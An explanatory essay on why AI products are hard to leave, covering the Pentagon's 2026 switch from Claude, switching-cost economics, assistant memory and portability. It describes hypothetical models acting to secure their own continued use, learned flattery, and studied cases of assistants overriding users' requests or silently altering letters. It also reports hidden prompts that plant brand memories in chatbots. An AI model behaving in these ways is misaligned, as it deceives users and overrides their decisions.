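# Do AI companies or AI models make AI hard to give up? Product design as an explanation for lock-in

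## Two explanations for growing dependence on AI

Many people and organisations now rely on AI systems such as chatbots and coding assistants, and some find a system hard to give up once their habits, files and software are built around it. A product's stickiness is how strongly it keeps its users, whatever the reason. One explanation is that companies choose features, prices, distribution and training targets that make leaving difficult (developer-engineered stickiness). Another is that the models, the trained neural networks that produce the answers inside those products, may behave in ways that keep people coming back. In the strongest version of this explanation, a model acts to secure its own continued use. Both explanations can be true at once, but they call for different remedies.

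### A customer that wanted to leave

The US Department of Defense provided a well-documented example in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved to run on classified military networks. The two sides then fell out because Anthropic wanted limits on mass surveillance of US citizens and on fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on using the software for all lawful purposes. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline for phasing Anthropic out and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

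Three weeks later, Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported what Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors had told Reuters about the move away from Claude. Palantir runs the Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. It had built prompts and automated workflows with Anthropic's coding tool and would have to rebuild parts of its software. Developers stood to lose the agents (programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks) they had built to sift large amounts of data. Joe Saunders, who heads the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to Microsoft Excel for queries Claude used to handle. Operators had also spent months learning Claude's quirks by trial and error. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict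 Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

The move took more than seven months, and the department announced its end on 5 October. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September that the move was about 90% complete and that the Maven work had moved "months ago". But *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, published by MyJoyOnline, cites people familiar with the matter who said that staff had still used Claude the week before the announcement and who described it as part of Maven. Michael had a migration to defend and several of the BBC's sources spoke anonymously, so the date on which Maven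 changed over remains uncertain. Part of the delay may have had causes other than difficulty. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly in the hope of a settlement, and the courts took until 25 September to uphold the designation in Washington, as MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* recounts.

Claude was hard to leave partly because of a certification delay, which came from the military's own requirements. The customer and its contractors had also built workflows around Claude because they were useful, and users had learned its quirks, as they would with any complicated tool. Many users also thought Claude was better. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that an official conceded in February that replacing it quickly would be difficult, because rivals were "just behind" in specialised government applications.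 None of this requires a scheme by Anthropic, and nothing in the reporting suggests that Claude did anything to keep its place.

### Leaving a vendor and leaving AI

The Pentagon gave up Claude but kept using AI, signing contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI. Michael concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute. One official told Vincent that staff had been ordered not to bring in any work they hadn't run through AI at least once. So the department was becoming less tied to one company while at least one of its offices required staff to use AI.

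Vendor lock-in means that switching costs are so high that users stay with one provider even though a rival would serve them better. Dependence on AI means that users cannot manage without some AI system, even when changing provider is easy. Features that hold users to one company explain lock-in but do little by themselves to explain dependence. If a regulator made every chat history exportable and every interface interchangeable, switching costs would fall almost to zero, but an office that had forgotten how to do the work by hand would still be unable to stop using AI.

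*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) allows for a position between the two explanations. It separates an organisation's ties to a software platform, to infrastructure and to the AI models with which it produces its own software, and defines sovereignty as the ability to choose between relevant alternatives and to switch. That is a sensible goal for a buyer, and using several competing providers at once (multi-homing) achieves much of it. But a buyer who can choose among AI suppliers may still depend completely on having one of them, just as a household with four electricity companies to choose from still needs electricity.

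The obstacle to stopping is then practical. If finance, logistics or medicine run through an AI system, an organisation can keep the legal authority and the physical means to turn it off but still have no workable alternative. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this situation under the heading of human dependence. It proposes independent fallback systems, people who retain the expertise, and tested transition procedures, but does not include data portability among its remedies.

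*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) gives this kind of trap a formula, adapted from the economist Brian Arthur's work on technological lock-in. The value to one person of handing work to AI is

U = P(n)/C + r·n

where n is the number of people who do so, P the rate at which the work comes out right, C the effort it costs, and r the gain from doing as others do. Because C is small, delegation pays at first. As n grows, P falls, since errors slip through and people lose the ability to catch them. But r·n rises. For as long as r is larger than the drop in P/C that each further adopter brings, delegating becomes more attractive to the individual while everybody's results get worse. No vendor appears anywhere in the formula, and its users could change provider every week without escaping. How fast P falls in real workplaces is an empirical question that the algebra leaves open.

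Kim, Lee and colleagues call this wider condition "AI Lock-In" in *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They define it as excessive reliance on AI systems that leads to loss of skill, weakens people's capacity to function independently, and creates vulnerabilities when the systems become unavailable or compromised. By this definition, someone who moves freely between several chatbots can be locked in. They trace lock-in through individuals, society and nations, from the atrophy of one person's skills to failures of national infrastructure, and expect service disruptions or geopolitical conflict to amplify it. They use scenarios to argue that the harm escalates, so their argument is better read as an account of how it could unfold than as a measurement of how far it has gone. *Brainrot*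 (2026) reviews studies that link over-reliance and overconfidence to a higher risk of cognitive decline, and adds addiction to the list of harms.

A different literature uses "lock-in" in yet another sense. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-In*, ask whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of what human minds do, would make it technically feasible to fix values, political regimes and other features of civilisation in place for an extremely long time. Qiu, He and Chugh (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that models learn from people and people absorb the models' output, in a loop that may entrench the beliefs both already hold. Using simulations and data on real GPT use, they found sudden and lasting drops in the diversity of ideas after new GPT versions came out, which fits their hypothesis. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in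 *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that gradual adoption of AI could end in an irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. Dependence on AI could contribute to any of these outcomes, but a person's reluctance to cancel a chatbot subscription is not evidence for any of them.

### The economics of staying

A simple rule describes the choice between two providers. Let a be what the present product is worth to a user each month after paying for it, b what the rival would be worth, T the number of months over which the user expects to benefit, and s the switching cost, which is everything the user loses or must redo in moving. The user stays unless

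(b − a) × T > s

If a rival product would be worth $10 more a month to a user who plans a year ahead, switching would gain them $120. If switching would also take $200 worth of time and trouble, staying is reasonable. Over two years the gain would be $240, and staying would no longer be reasonable. Vendor lock-in occurs when the rival is worth more to the user than their current product and they stay anyway. If the current product is worth at least as much as the rival, the user stays because the product is good. An observer who sees only that the customer renewed cannot tell whether the customer was locked in or had a good product.

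Michael remarked that the leading AI model changes every month and perhaps every week, which would make the T in the rule short. An advantage that will last three months counts for only three months, so a fast race between models can make people less willing to switch for any one lead, unless it is very large.

Economists have studied the firm's side of the transaction, mostly since the 1980s. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) defines a switching cost as one that arises when a buyer has to repeat, for a new seller, an investment specific to the current one. The investment may be in equipment, in setting up a relationship or in learning to use the product. The cost may also be psychological, since people come to prefer what they have already chosen. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish learning costs from transactional ones. Somebody who has learned two programs can go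 back to the old one without learning it again, whereas hired equipment has to be returned at every switch. Operators who know Claude's quirks have incurred a learning cost, while the effort of recertification looks more like a transactional one. Companies can also create purely contractual switching costs through pricing, as airlines do with frequent-flyer schemes.

Their simplest model shows why firms compete for new customers and then charge existing ones more. Two identical firms sell to one customer over two periods, at a cost of c₁ in the first and c₂ in the second, and neither can commit in advance to its second-period price. After buying from one firm in the first period, the customer must pay s to switch to the other. The rival can't profitably charge less than c₂ in the second period, so the incumbent can charge just under c₂ + s and keep the sale. Both firms anticipate this later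 profit of s, so they cut the first-period price to c₁ − s to win the customer.

With costs of $20 in each period and a switching cost of $8, the customer pays $12 and then $28. The total is $40, exactly what it would have been without any switching cost. In this bare version lock-in harms nobody, and there is nothing predatory about the low opening price. (Cheap or free access to an AI product is what the model would lead one to expect, but also what one would expect of a firm that thinks its costs will fall.)

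Lock-in becomes harmful under slightly more realistic assumptions. If customers can choose how much to buy, they buy too much at the initial bargain price and too little at the later, higher one. Firms may not pass all of their expected profit back to new customers, and they may exploit their own customers instead of competing for each other's. Klemperer (2005) reports in *Network Effects and Switching Costs* that switching costs raise profits and lower social welfare in most theoretical models, but concedes that there is little convincing empirical evidence for this. A firm that must charge everyone the same price has to choose between a high price that profits from old customers and a low price that attracts new ones. Firms with many old customers tend towards the high price, so newcomers can undercut them. But lock-in is often profitable, so some firms spend money to create it. Klemperer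 gives the example of Gillette, which repeatedly redesigned its razors so that competitors' blades would not fit.

The existing measurements come from older markets. Farrell and Klemperer discuss one that is close to the Pentagon case. Greenstein studied how US federal agencies bought mainframe computers in the 1970s and found that an agency tended to buy again from its existing vendor, even after he controlled for other reasons the two might suit each other. Farrell and Klemperer criticize such studies for treating buyers as if they never looked ahead, because the theory depends on buyers looking ahead.

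*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) applies the invest-then-harvest pattern to suppliers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other firms build products, and argues that public procurement is poorly equipped to discipline them even before lock-in sets in. Other evidence suggests the effect may be weaker. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists chat history and the setup of coding agents among the obstacles to switching that protect American AI companies, but judges them "not insurmountable". By July 2026 the closed models of the four leading US laboratories made up only 23% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models through one interface, although their absolute use was still growing. OpenRouter's customers could already switch easily, so the figure probably overstates how mobile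 other users are.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) goes further and predicts that AI agents will do the moving by transferring data, rebuilding settings and testing integrations. That would shrink s wherever switching consists of tedious work that people can specify and check. Agents would help with Maven's prompts, but they would do much less about a certification process that takes a year because officials have to satisfy themselves that a system is safe on a classified network.

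### How a model can be involved

Stored files, integrations, a contract or a default setting can make an AI product hard to give up, even when the model only does its job and nothing in how it treats people adds to the lock-in. Based on the published evidence, the Pentagon case is an example of this.

Learned retention behaviour is model behaviour that keeps users because training or prompting favoured it, without the model having a goal of keeping them. In training, developers score a model's responses (the score is the reward signal) and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. If the score reflects whether users liked an answer, flattery can score well and the model can learn to flatter, as OpenAI's GPT-4o did after an update in April 2025. This can happen even if the model has no representation of user loyalty. The company is responsible because it chose the reward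 signal, but users stay because of what the model writes, so removing the memory feature or making data formats open would not change that.

The model agency explanation makes a stronger claim, that a model acts to maintain its own use or influence and adapts its behaviour to that end. Strong attachment among users does not establish this. After OpenAI retired GPT-4o, people campaigned under the name Keep4o to bring it back, but a model can inspire such devotion without pursuing any goal.

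The worry that a model might seek influence is older than these products. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described it in his widely read 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. In the first part of the essay, machine learning makes people better and better at getting what they can measure, which leads to a slow catastrophe because what they can measure is not what they want. In the second, training produces "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence, as happens in competitive economies and ecosystems. The reasoning is that training selects for performance regardless of motive, so it keeps a system that performs well to gain influence as readily as one that simply aims to perform well.

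A company that trains a chatbot to raise its daily user count fits Christiano's story about measurement. Only his story about greedy patterns involves agency on the model's part, and he presents it as something training could produce, without an observed case in a product. The two would look much alike to users.

### Usefulness as the baseline

Neither explanation is needed when a product's usefulness already explains why people keep using it. If it saves them hours and its rivals are worse, they will stay even if nothing else makes it hard to leave.

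Usefulness is hard to separate from lock-in. A US official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, and attributed the difference to the government platform's lack of programming access, agents and a link to the inbox. Those same integrations make a product hard to leave. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* has the same problem with prices. Users pay a substantial premium for something beyond raw capability, but the premium reflects both reliability, which is a benefit, and the avoidance of migration costs.

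A forced switch provides a little evidence, because it shows what people think of the alternative after they have changed over. Michael claimed in September that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT versions much better than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok faster than both. If he is right, some of the reluctance in March came from mistaking familiarity for quality. But Michael was defending his own policy, and the models had changed in the six months since, so his comparison differs from the one staff faced when the order came.

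### What each explanation predicts

If people keep using an AI product only because it is useful, they should leave soon after a better one appears, and they should mostly prefer the model they already use when they compare answers without knowing which model wrote them.

If company decisions make AI hard to give up, two firms with equally good models but different memory, integration or bundling should keep their customers to different degrees. Firms should also offer new customers low prices and established customers worse terms. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) formally proposes that the more a leading firm's AI remembers about its users relative to what they can retain or control, the harder it is for them to switch and the larger the firm's share of consumer interactions, with both effects weaker where people can take their history to another provider. If the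 barriers to switching are removed, users should spread across rivals while total use of AI stays roughly the same.

If a model has learned to keep users coming back, that behaviour should be visible in its conversations, even when it runs without memory or bundles. Changing the reward signal or the instructions should strengthen or weaken the behaviour. Information about the model's own future should make no difference.

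If models themselves act to make AI hard to give up, a model would behave differently on learning that a user was about to leave or that its developer planned to replace it. It would also look for another way to stay in use when developers blocked one. The most informative cases are those in which the model's continued use costs its developer money, because when continued use benefits both, the company's ordinary commercial incentives would produce the same behaviour.

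Most of this should not affect people's dependence on AI as such. They would still be dependent even if they could take everything with them to another provider and the model had no stake in keeping them. Their dependence would show if every provider went down at once and they tried to do the work themselves.

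## Assistant memory and the cost of starting again

Someone who switches chatbots starts with an assistant that has no record of their work, their family or how they like their answers. They leave behind the old assistant's memory, which is the stored facts and past chats that the product feeds back to the model in later conversations. Companies choose whether and how to build memory, so any lock-in it causes is developer-engineered. But memory also makes the product better, so a customer who stays because of it may simply have a good assistant.

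### How memory reaches the model

A language model answers from the text it receives, called the prompt. If it is to use something a person mentioned last month, the product has to add that information to today's prompt. To study the side effects, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, built a simplified system of this kind. It attaches to the question a short profile in plain language, covering such things as the user's age, job, health and preferences. It also searches old conversations. A program first decides whether the question calls for them at all. If it does, the program compares the question with each stored passage and puts the closest few (three, in the main results) in front of the question. The comparison uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The similarity between a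 question q and a passage h is

sim(q, h) = (q · h) / (|q| |h|)

which is close to 1 when the two texts are about the same thing and close to 0 when they have little in common. The model reads the profile, the passages and the question as one text, and the numbers it learned in training do not change. In a system like this the memory is ordinary text in a database, and another company's model could read it just as well. Whatever makes it hard to move comes from how a company stores it and what the company lets users do with it.

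ChatGPT's memory has become more automatic over time. In April 2024, OpenAI introduced saved memories, a list of details that ChatGPT wrote down during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember that". According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company added a background process in April 2025 that condenses past chats without being asked. A more capable version, released in June 2026, also revises entries as time passes, so a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one.

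According to OpenAI's help article *Memory in ChatGPT*, the system can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. It looks for relevant context only when that is likely to improve an answer. In OpenAI's demonstration, a diver asks what to buy to use automatic flash with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list and leaves the diver to check what fits. With memory, it names the diver's camera, housing and two flash units and recommends a particular trigger.

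Claude can carry context from earlier conversations into new ones and, on paid plans only, search those conversations, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Google's Gemini also has a memory setting.

### What users can see, correct and delete

ChatGPT users can open a summary of what ChatGPT has stored about them, correct it, or ask ChatGPT not to mention something. OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details, and that the sources listed under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. Asking ChatGPT not to mention a fact does not delete it. To remove a saved memory fully, a user has to delete both the memory and the chat where they first shared the information, then remove the information from any files, connected apps and summaries that also contain it. Turning memory off does not delete past chats, so ChatGPT can form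 new memories from them if the user turns memory back on.

These controls matter because users write little of the memory themselves. Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 80 people, who obtained their records under European data protection law and donated them. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without an explicit request from the user, and about 28% contained information that the law classes as sensitive. The study covered GPT-4o before the 2026 redesign, so the proportions may have changed, but a system that condenses chats in the background probably relies even less on explicit requests. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, also found in July 2025 that chatbots sometimes brought back memories that users had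 deleted.

OpenAI's help article covers reviewing, correcting and deleting memory but describes no way to export it as a file, though users can ask ChatGPT what it remembers and copy the reply. Memory is also tied to an account. In October 2026 OpenAI began letting people stay signed in to two accounts on a phone, but each account keeps its own chats and memory, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Staying with one provider doesn't guarantee that memory will carry over either. When Anthropic moved Claude users to a new memory system, those who thought Claude had forgotten something had until 9 September 2026 to export the old memory.

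### The price of re-teaching

The stay-or-switch rule can include the dollar cost of losing an assistant's memory. In the earlier example, a rival is worth $10 more a month to a user who plans a year ahead, a gain of $120. If teaching the new assistant everything the old one had stored takes ten hours, and the user values an hour at $20, the switching cost is $200 and the user stays with the worse product. If an import tool cuts the work to two hours, the cost falls to $40 and the user should switch. These figures, like the others in the table, are illustrative.

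| How the user starts again | Switching cost | Months for a $10 monthly gain to repay it |
|---|---|---|
| Re-teaches the new assistant by hand: 10 hours at $20 | $200 | 20 |
| Uses an import tool and checks the result: 2 hours at $20 | $40 | 4 |
| Does nothing and lets the new assistant learn from ordinary use | $45 | 4.5 |

The last row assumes that a complete memory is worth $15 a month and that the new assistant builds one evenly over six months. On those assumptions, the user loses an average of $7.50 a month in value, or $45 in total. Few people would spend ten hours re-teaching an assistant if waiting cost them less than a quarter as much. Automatic memory therefore makes it easier to switch to a new assistant, even though it also makes the old one harder to leave. Re-teaching by hand is more realistic for someone who needs the full context on the first day, such as a consultant in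 the middle of a project.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Somebody who values their time at less than $12 an hour would still gain by moving even if re-teaching takes ten hours. If the lead is expected to last only three months, the gain is $30, which is less than the value of the two hours it takes to move with the import tool. Good import tools may therefore persuade fewer people to move than their makers hope.

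All of this treats the loss of memory as a one-off cost. If the new assistant could never match the old one's memory, the user would lose the $15 every month, and a rival with a model worth $10 more a month would be $5 a month worse overall. Switching would then never be worthwhile, however far ahead the user planned. Whether memory can lock people in permanently therefore depends on how much of it they can move or rebuild.

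### What the import tools move

Anthropic and Google both released tools in 2026 for bringing memory over from competitors. According to Anthropic's support pages, the user copies a prompt from Claude into the old chatbot, beginning "I'm moving to another service and need to export my data", and then pastes the resulting summary into Claude. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* notes that Claude may take up to 24 hours to absorb the summary. It also recommends ChatGPT's slower "Thinking" mode because it produces a more thorough summary. Two users with the same history can therefore transfer different amounts of it, so the headline overstates how complete the transfer is.

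*The New AI Chatbot Battleground*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes two ways to move to Gemini. One uses a prompt in much the same way. The other lets people upload an archive of their old chats, which Gemini indexes so they can search and continue them. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* warns that an interrupted import may bring over only some of the chats. Google saves imported chats in the user's activity log and uses them to improve its services, including by training models, although users can delete them. Meta also accepts chat files, according to *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* in the newsletter Tech and Social Cohesion (2026).

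Users lose something whichever way they transfer their data. A summary contains only what the old assistant puts into it, so its completeness depends on the product the user is leaving. An archive contains the conversations, but the new provider has to work out its own profile from them. Neither transfers permission to read the user's inbox, which the user has to grant again. What the user has learned about the old model's quirks doesn't carry over either, which was a large part of the trouble at the Pentagon.

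Some of the memory that does transfer may be unwelcome. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Microsoft researchers found more than fifty prompts from 31 companies hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts instructed chatbots to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. A user who pastes an old memory into a new assistant without reading it could copy such an instruction too.

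CDT built a tool called Selective Memory for people who want to move only part of their history. It searches a user's exported ChatGPT or Claude history with keyword and pattern rules and flags conversations that may be sensitive, such as those about health, money or location. The user chooses what to keep and what to black out, then gets an edited file for the new service. The tool runs entirely on the user's device. But the user has to install Python, a programming language, and review conversations individually, which could easily take longer than the two hours in the example. CDT presents the tool as a demonstration meant to prompt the AI companies to act. Tech and Social Cohesion points out that keyword rules written around common privacy risks may miss information that is dangerous in a war zone, such as a person's religion or attendance at a protest.

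### Why companies favour importing over exporting

An import tool brings a company customers, while an export tool helps its own customers leave. Imagine 100 users, of whom 80 use assistant A and 20 use assistant B, and suppose that one in ten on each side would prefer the other assistant if moving took no effort. Easy movement in both directions would bring B eight customers from A and A two from B. B has much less to lose from exporting, so it can support portability in both directions. That fits what happened in 2026. When Google launched its tools, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users and Gemini had 750 million monthly ones. Fewer people use an assistant every week than every month, so the gap on a common measure was larger than 150 million.

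A dominant company can't easily stop rivals from importing users' memories by prompt, because the method needs only a chatbot that answers its own customers' questions. But the company can decline to build a better way to transfer them. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that platforms have both the incentive and the resources to do the minimum when regulators require portability. Its example is Facebook, which gradually restricted other companies' access to its data as the data became more valuable. This shows the incentive, but Facebook was tightening its own rules, so it is weaker evidence about how firms respond to a legal duty.

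Exporting data is sometimes difficult for security reasons, not because a company is trying to keep its users. A full chat archive is dangerous to keep on a phone, and a careless direct transfer could give it to an impostor. In *The path forward for AI personal data portability* (2025), the Data Transfer Initiative, which works on moving personal data between services, calls for AI products to communicate through open protocols without unduly restrictive terms. It also wants companies that exchange data directly to check each other's security and confirm who the user is. A company that wanted to delay could cite those checks, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was sincere.

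European law supplies some of the missing incentive. Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to receive their personal data in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format" and to pass it to another company. This right covers data that the person has provided, which clearly includes chat transcripts. Profiles that a system infers from those transcripts are a harder case, and the background processes now produce more and more of these profiles. Two newer EU laws help less. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, extends portability to data from connected devices. The Digital Markets Act stops the largest platforms from combining personal data across their core services without consent, which limits how a memory can grow but does not help anyone move it to another company.

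A new assistant may be able to learn a lot about a user from transcripts alone. Wang, Lin and colleagues asked 15 people to download their own data from services such as Amazon, Google and X, and had AI agents use it to predict what they would buy. In each of 351 test cases, an agent ranked a list that mixed products the person bought over the next three months with 40 they didn't buy. With Amazon data alone, the top five included at least one actual purchase 86.6% of the time. Adding Google and YouTube history raised that to 90.0%. The improvement is small and the sample tiny, but the agents worked from ordinary exports that had no common format. If the result holds for chat histories, a new assistant could rebuild much of a user's context from files the old provider already has to hand over.

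Other groups want a shared standard. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* proposes a layer of personal context that users control and share selectively with different tools. In *Memory Belongs to the User*, Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia (2026) propose a common format and complain that each vendor keeps memory in an incompatible form with "no way to move it". They are right that the formats are incompatible, but "no way to move it" is an overstatement because the import tools already existed.

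### Theories of memory as power

In *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships*, Dorri and Zwick describe an imbalance that arises when one side of a relationship can record, keep and recombine its shared history far better than the other. They draw on a sociological theory in which one party gains power as the other comes to depend on something it controls, and loses power as the other finds alternatives. Here, that something is the record of past conversations. The assistant can function without the person's memory, but the person gradually comes to rely on the assistant to remember what they decided and why.

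They also propose that this handing-over lowers people's confidence in their own memory, and that assistant memory improves well-being up to a threshold and harms it beyond that. Both proposals are testable, but the paper is purely theoretical. It offers no data for them or for its proposal that assistant memory raises switching costs and market concentration, and it gives no number for the threshold. Losing confidence in their own memory would also make people dependent on AI in general, and moving to a competitor would not restore that confidence.

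Brcic (2025), in *The Memory Wars*, makes the bolder claims that an assistant's usefulness grows more than proportionally with the depth of its memory, an effect he calls "Network Effect 2.0", and that memory is the most powerful lock-in mechanism yet created. He describes this growth with formulas for the value of communication networks. One of them, Reed's law, is based on the number of groups that n members could form, which is roughly 2ⁿ. Ten members can form about a thousand groups and twenty about a million.

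The formula is hard to believe when applied literally to memory, because it would make an assistant with twenty facts about a user a thousand times as valuable as one with ten. The first few facts, such as a person's job, diet and language, probably provide most of the value, and later ones go out of date. Brcic calls the growth only "potentially" exponential and acknowledges that somebody still has to measure it. His evidence is mostly his own preference for the assistant with which he had the longest history. He also predicts, again without data, that markets will be winner-take-all and that users will feel they are losing part of themselves when they change assistants.

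There seems to be no published measurement of how much memory affects whether people stay or switch. Brcic leaves this to future work, suggesting that researchers compare retention with and without memory and measure how long people take to reach the same performance on a new platform. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that on OpenAI's internal tests, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026 and adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%. These improvements probably make people more inclined to stay, but the tests measured how well memory works, not whether users cancel.

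The import tools are indirect evidence, since Google and Anthropic probably would not have built them unless they believed that accumulated context was keeping people with ChatGPT. They could be wrong about how many people it keeps. OpenAI could make a rough estimate, because it released the June 2026 version to paying users in the United States first and planned to reach other countries and free users over the following weeks. It could compare how many people left in each group during the gap, although free and paying users differ in other ways too.

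### When history works against the user

Memory can also make an assistant worse. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested 13 models on 3,000 hand-checked cases, with and without a user profile and retrieved conversations. With personal context, the models brought up irrelevant personal details, left out useful options, and agreed with users too readily. Average scores on these three problems worsened by 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%, respectively. The tests used invented conversations, so they show that memory can cause these problems but not how often ChatGPT or Claude users encounter them.

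A different problem arises when people change their minds and an assistant lets the picture it has formed of them override their current request without permission. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) calls this "relational schema lock-in". The term does not refer to being unable to change provider.

Yang's first study collected 118 public reports of related behaviour. Yang kept 109 of the 7,786 records found by searching Reddit, Hacker News and two app-review platforms, and found the other nine in a separate search of the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. In one report, a user asked for one more image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant refused, listed the day's earlier "final" attempts and accused the user of procrastinating. People post about what annoys or surprises them, so the reports are weak evidence of how common this behaviour is.

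The second study reproduced the pattern in six models. Each model spent ten rounds discussing a company's removal of a senior employee, Alex, with a simulated executive who defended the decision, wavered over it or came to regret it. The executive then asked for a letter that went against the direction of the conversation, such as an offer to take Alex back. The models wrote the letter in 197 of 270 runs. GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45 of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4-Pro in 44 each, GLM-5 in 34, Kimi K2.6 in 26 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 4.

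The conversation history made the difference, since five of the models fulfilled all 130 of the same requests when they received them with no conversation beforehand. Even when models complied, 71 of the 197 letters contained changes nobody had requested, mostly apologies and conciliatory phrases. In a further test, a founder talked through a stock market listing and then decided to keep the company private. Only 9 of 90 responses contained the email the founder wanted. Another 36 contained an email that only paused or delayed the listing, and the remaining 45 withheld the email.

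In the third study, Yang tested what people do with a letter like that. The 360 participants managed an imaginary $10,000 investment, wrote a letter supporting it with an assistant, and then decided to pull out. The assistant's replies were all scripted. When it wrote the cancellation letter as requested, 53 of 60 people sent it. When it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing this out, 45 of 60 sent the altered letter and 7 sent a real cancellation. Eleven of the 45 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. Participants in this group rated the assistant as barely questioning their decision, much as those with the compliant assistant did. When the assistant objected openly, it was less deceptive but fewer people sent a letter (47% to 60%), though they always sent the one they had asked for.

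The experiment has weaknesses. Nobody had real money at stake, and 43% of those with the compliant assistant also ended up preferring a suspension, so some people would have changed their minds anyway. Yang excluded 125 other participants after a technical incident on the recruitment platform, but including them hardly changed the results. A larger weakness is that the histories in the second study came from one long conversation. Yang thinks memory carried between conversations would plausibly have the same effect, but has not tested this.

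If it does, some users will have a reason to want a blank memory. A person who has changed careers or left a partner might get better help from an assistant with no record of their old plans, and importing their full history could carry over old expectations.

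## Software built around one provider's model

A firm that builds software on a language model has more to move when it switches providers than a person whose chatbot has saved memories about them. The firm has built up program code, written instructions, tests, permissions and employee habits around the model, and no import tool can transfer all of that. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models" at the Pentagon. According to the magazine, the hardest part comes later, when engineers have to rewire everything they built around the old model.

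### What a firm has to redo

Software sends requests to a model and receives answers through an application programming interface (API), which fixes the format of both. Each provider wrote its own, so the names of settings, the error codes and the way a model requests a web search can all differ. Most of these differences come from ordinary engineering, and translating simple requests from one API to another is routine. Even models from the same company can differ. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), GPT-5 accepts a "minimal" setting for reasoning effort, but the models OpenAI recommends in its place do not. A provider can also add to the work of switching by offering features only through an interface that rivals haven't copied. GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, can use tools only through OpenAI's newer Responses API, not through the older Chat Completions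 interface that many rivals imitate. OpenAI may have good technical reasons for this, but it still makes the customer's software harder to move.

Prompts are harder to adapt to another model because no manual lists the differences. Developers find by trial and error which wording makes a model answer in the right format or leave out a disclaimer. Another model may follow the same wording more literally, which can break a program that expects a date in a particular place. This difficulty arises whenever two models learned from different data and feedback, even if no company designed it.

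A firm can estimate how much of this work it has to do by running a test suite, a collection of sample inputs with a way to judge the outputs, on a rival's model and counting the failures. This makes leaving easier, although the firm may have fitted some of the pass marks to the old model's habits. Small differences take many cases to detect. Suppose the current model passes 95% of 200 cases and the rival passes 93%. The gap is four cases, and the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 percentage points, so chance could easily explain it. Detecting a true two-point gap reliably would take roughly 2,200 cases, or fewer if the firm compares the two models case by case. A cautious firm may stay with its current model because it can't show that the rival is as good.

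Some firms fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. If the provider keeps the tuned model on its own servers, a firm that leaves takes only its examples and has to pay for the training again. The provider's choice creates this cost, but the provider has a reason besides retaining customers, because handing over the tuned model would mean handing over the underlying model it sells. A firm that stays can also lose its investment, since OpenAI's fine-tuned versions of GPT-5 stop working on the same day as GPT-5.

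An agent needs a harness, the program that passes the model's requests to files, browsers and other software and returns the results. Model companies sell their own harnesses, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and develop them alongside their models. This can make the agent work better but also make it harder to replace, so the engineering and commercial motives are difficult to separate. A firm that replaces the agent has to rebuild its workflows in another harness, as Palantir expected to do for parts of Maven. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, advises firms to check whether their prompts, project rules, tools, tests and workflows would still work without one provider's model on one platform.

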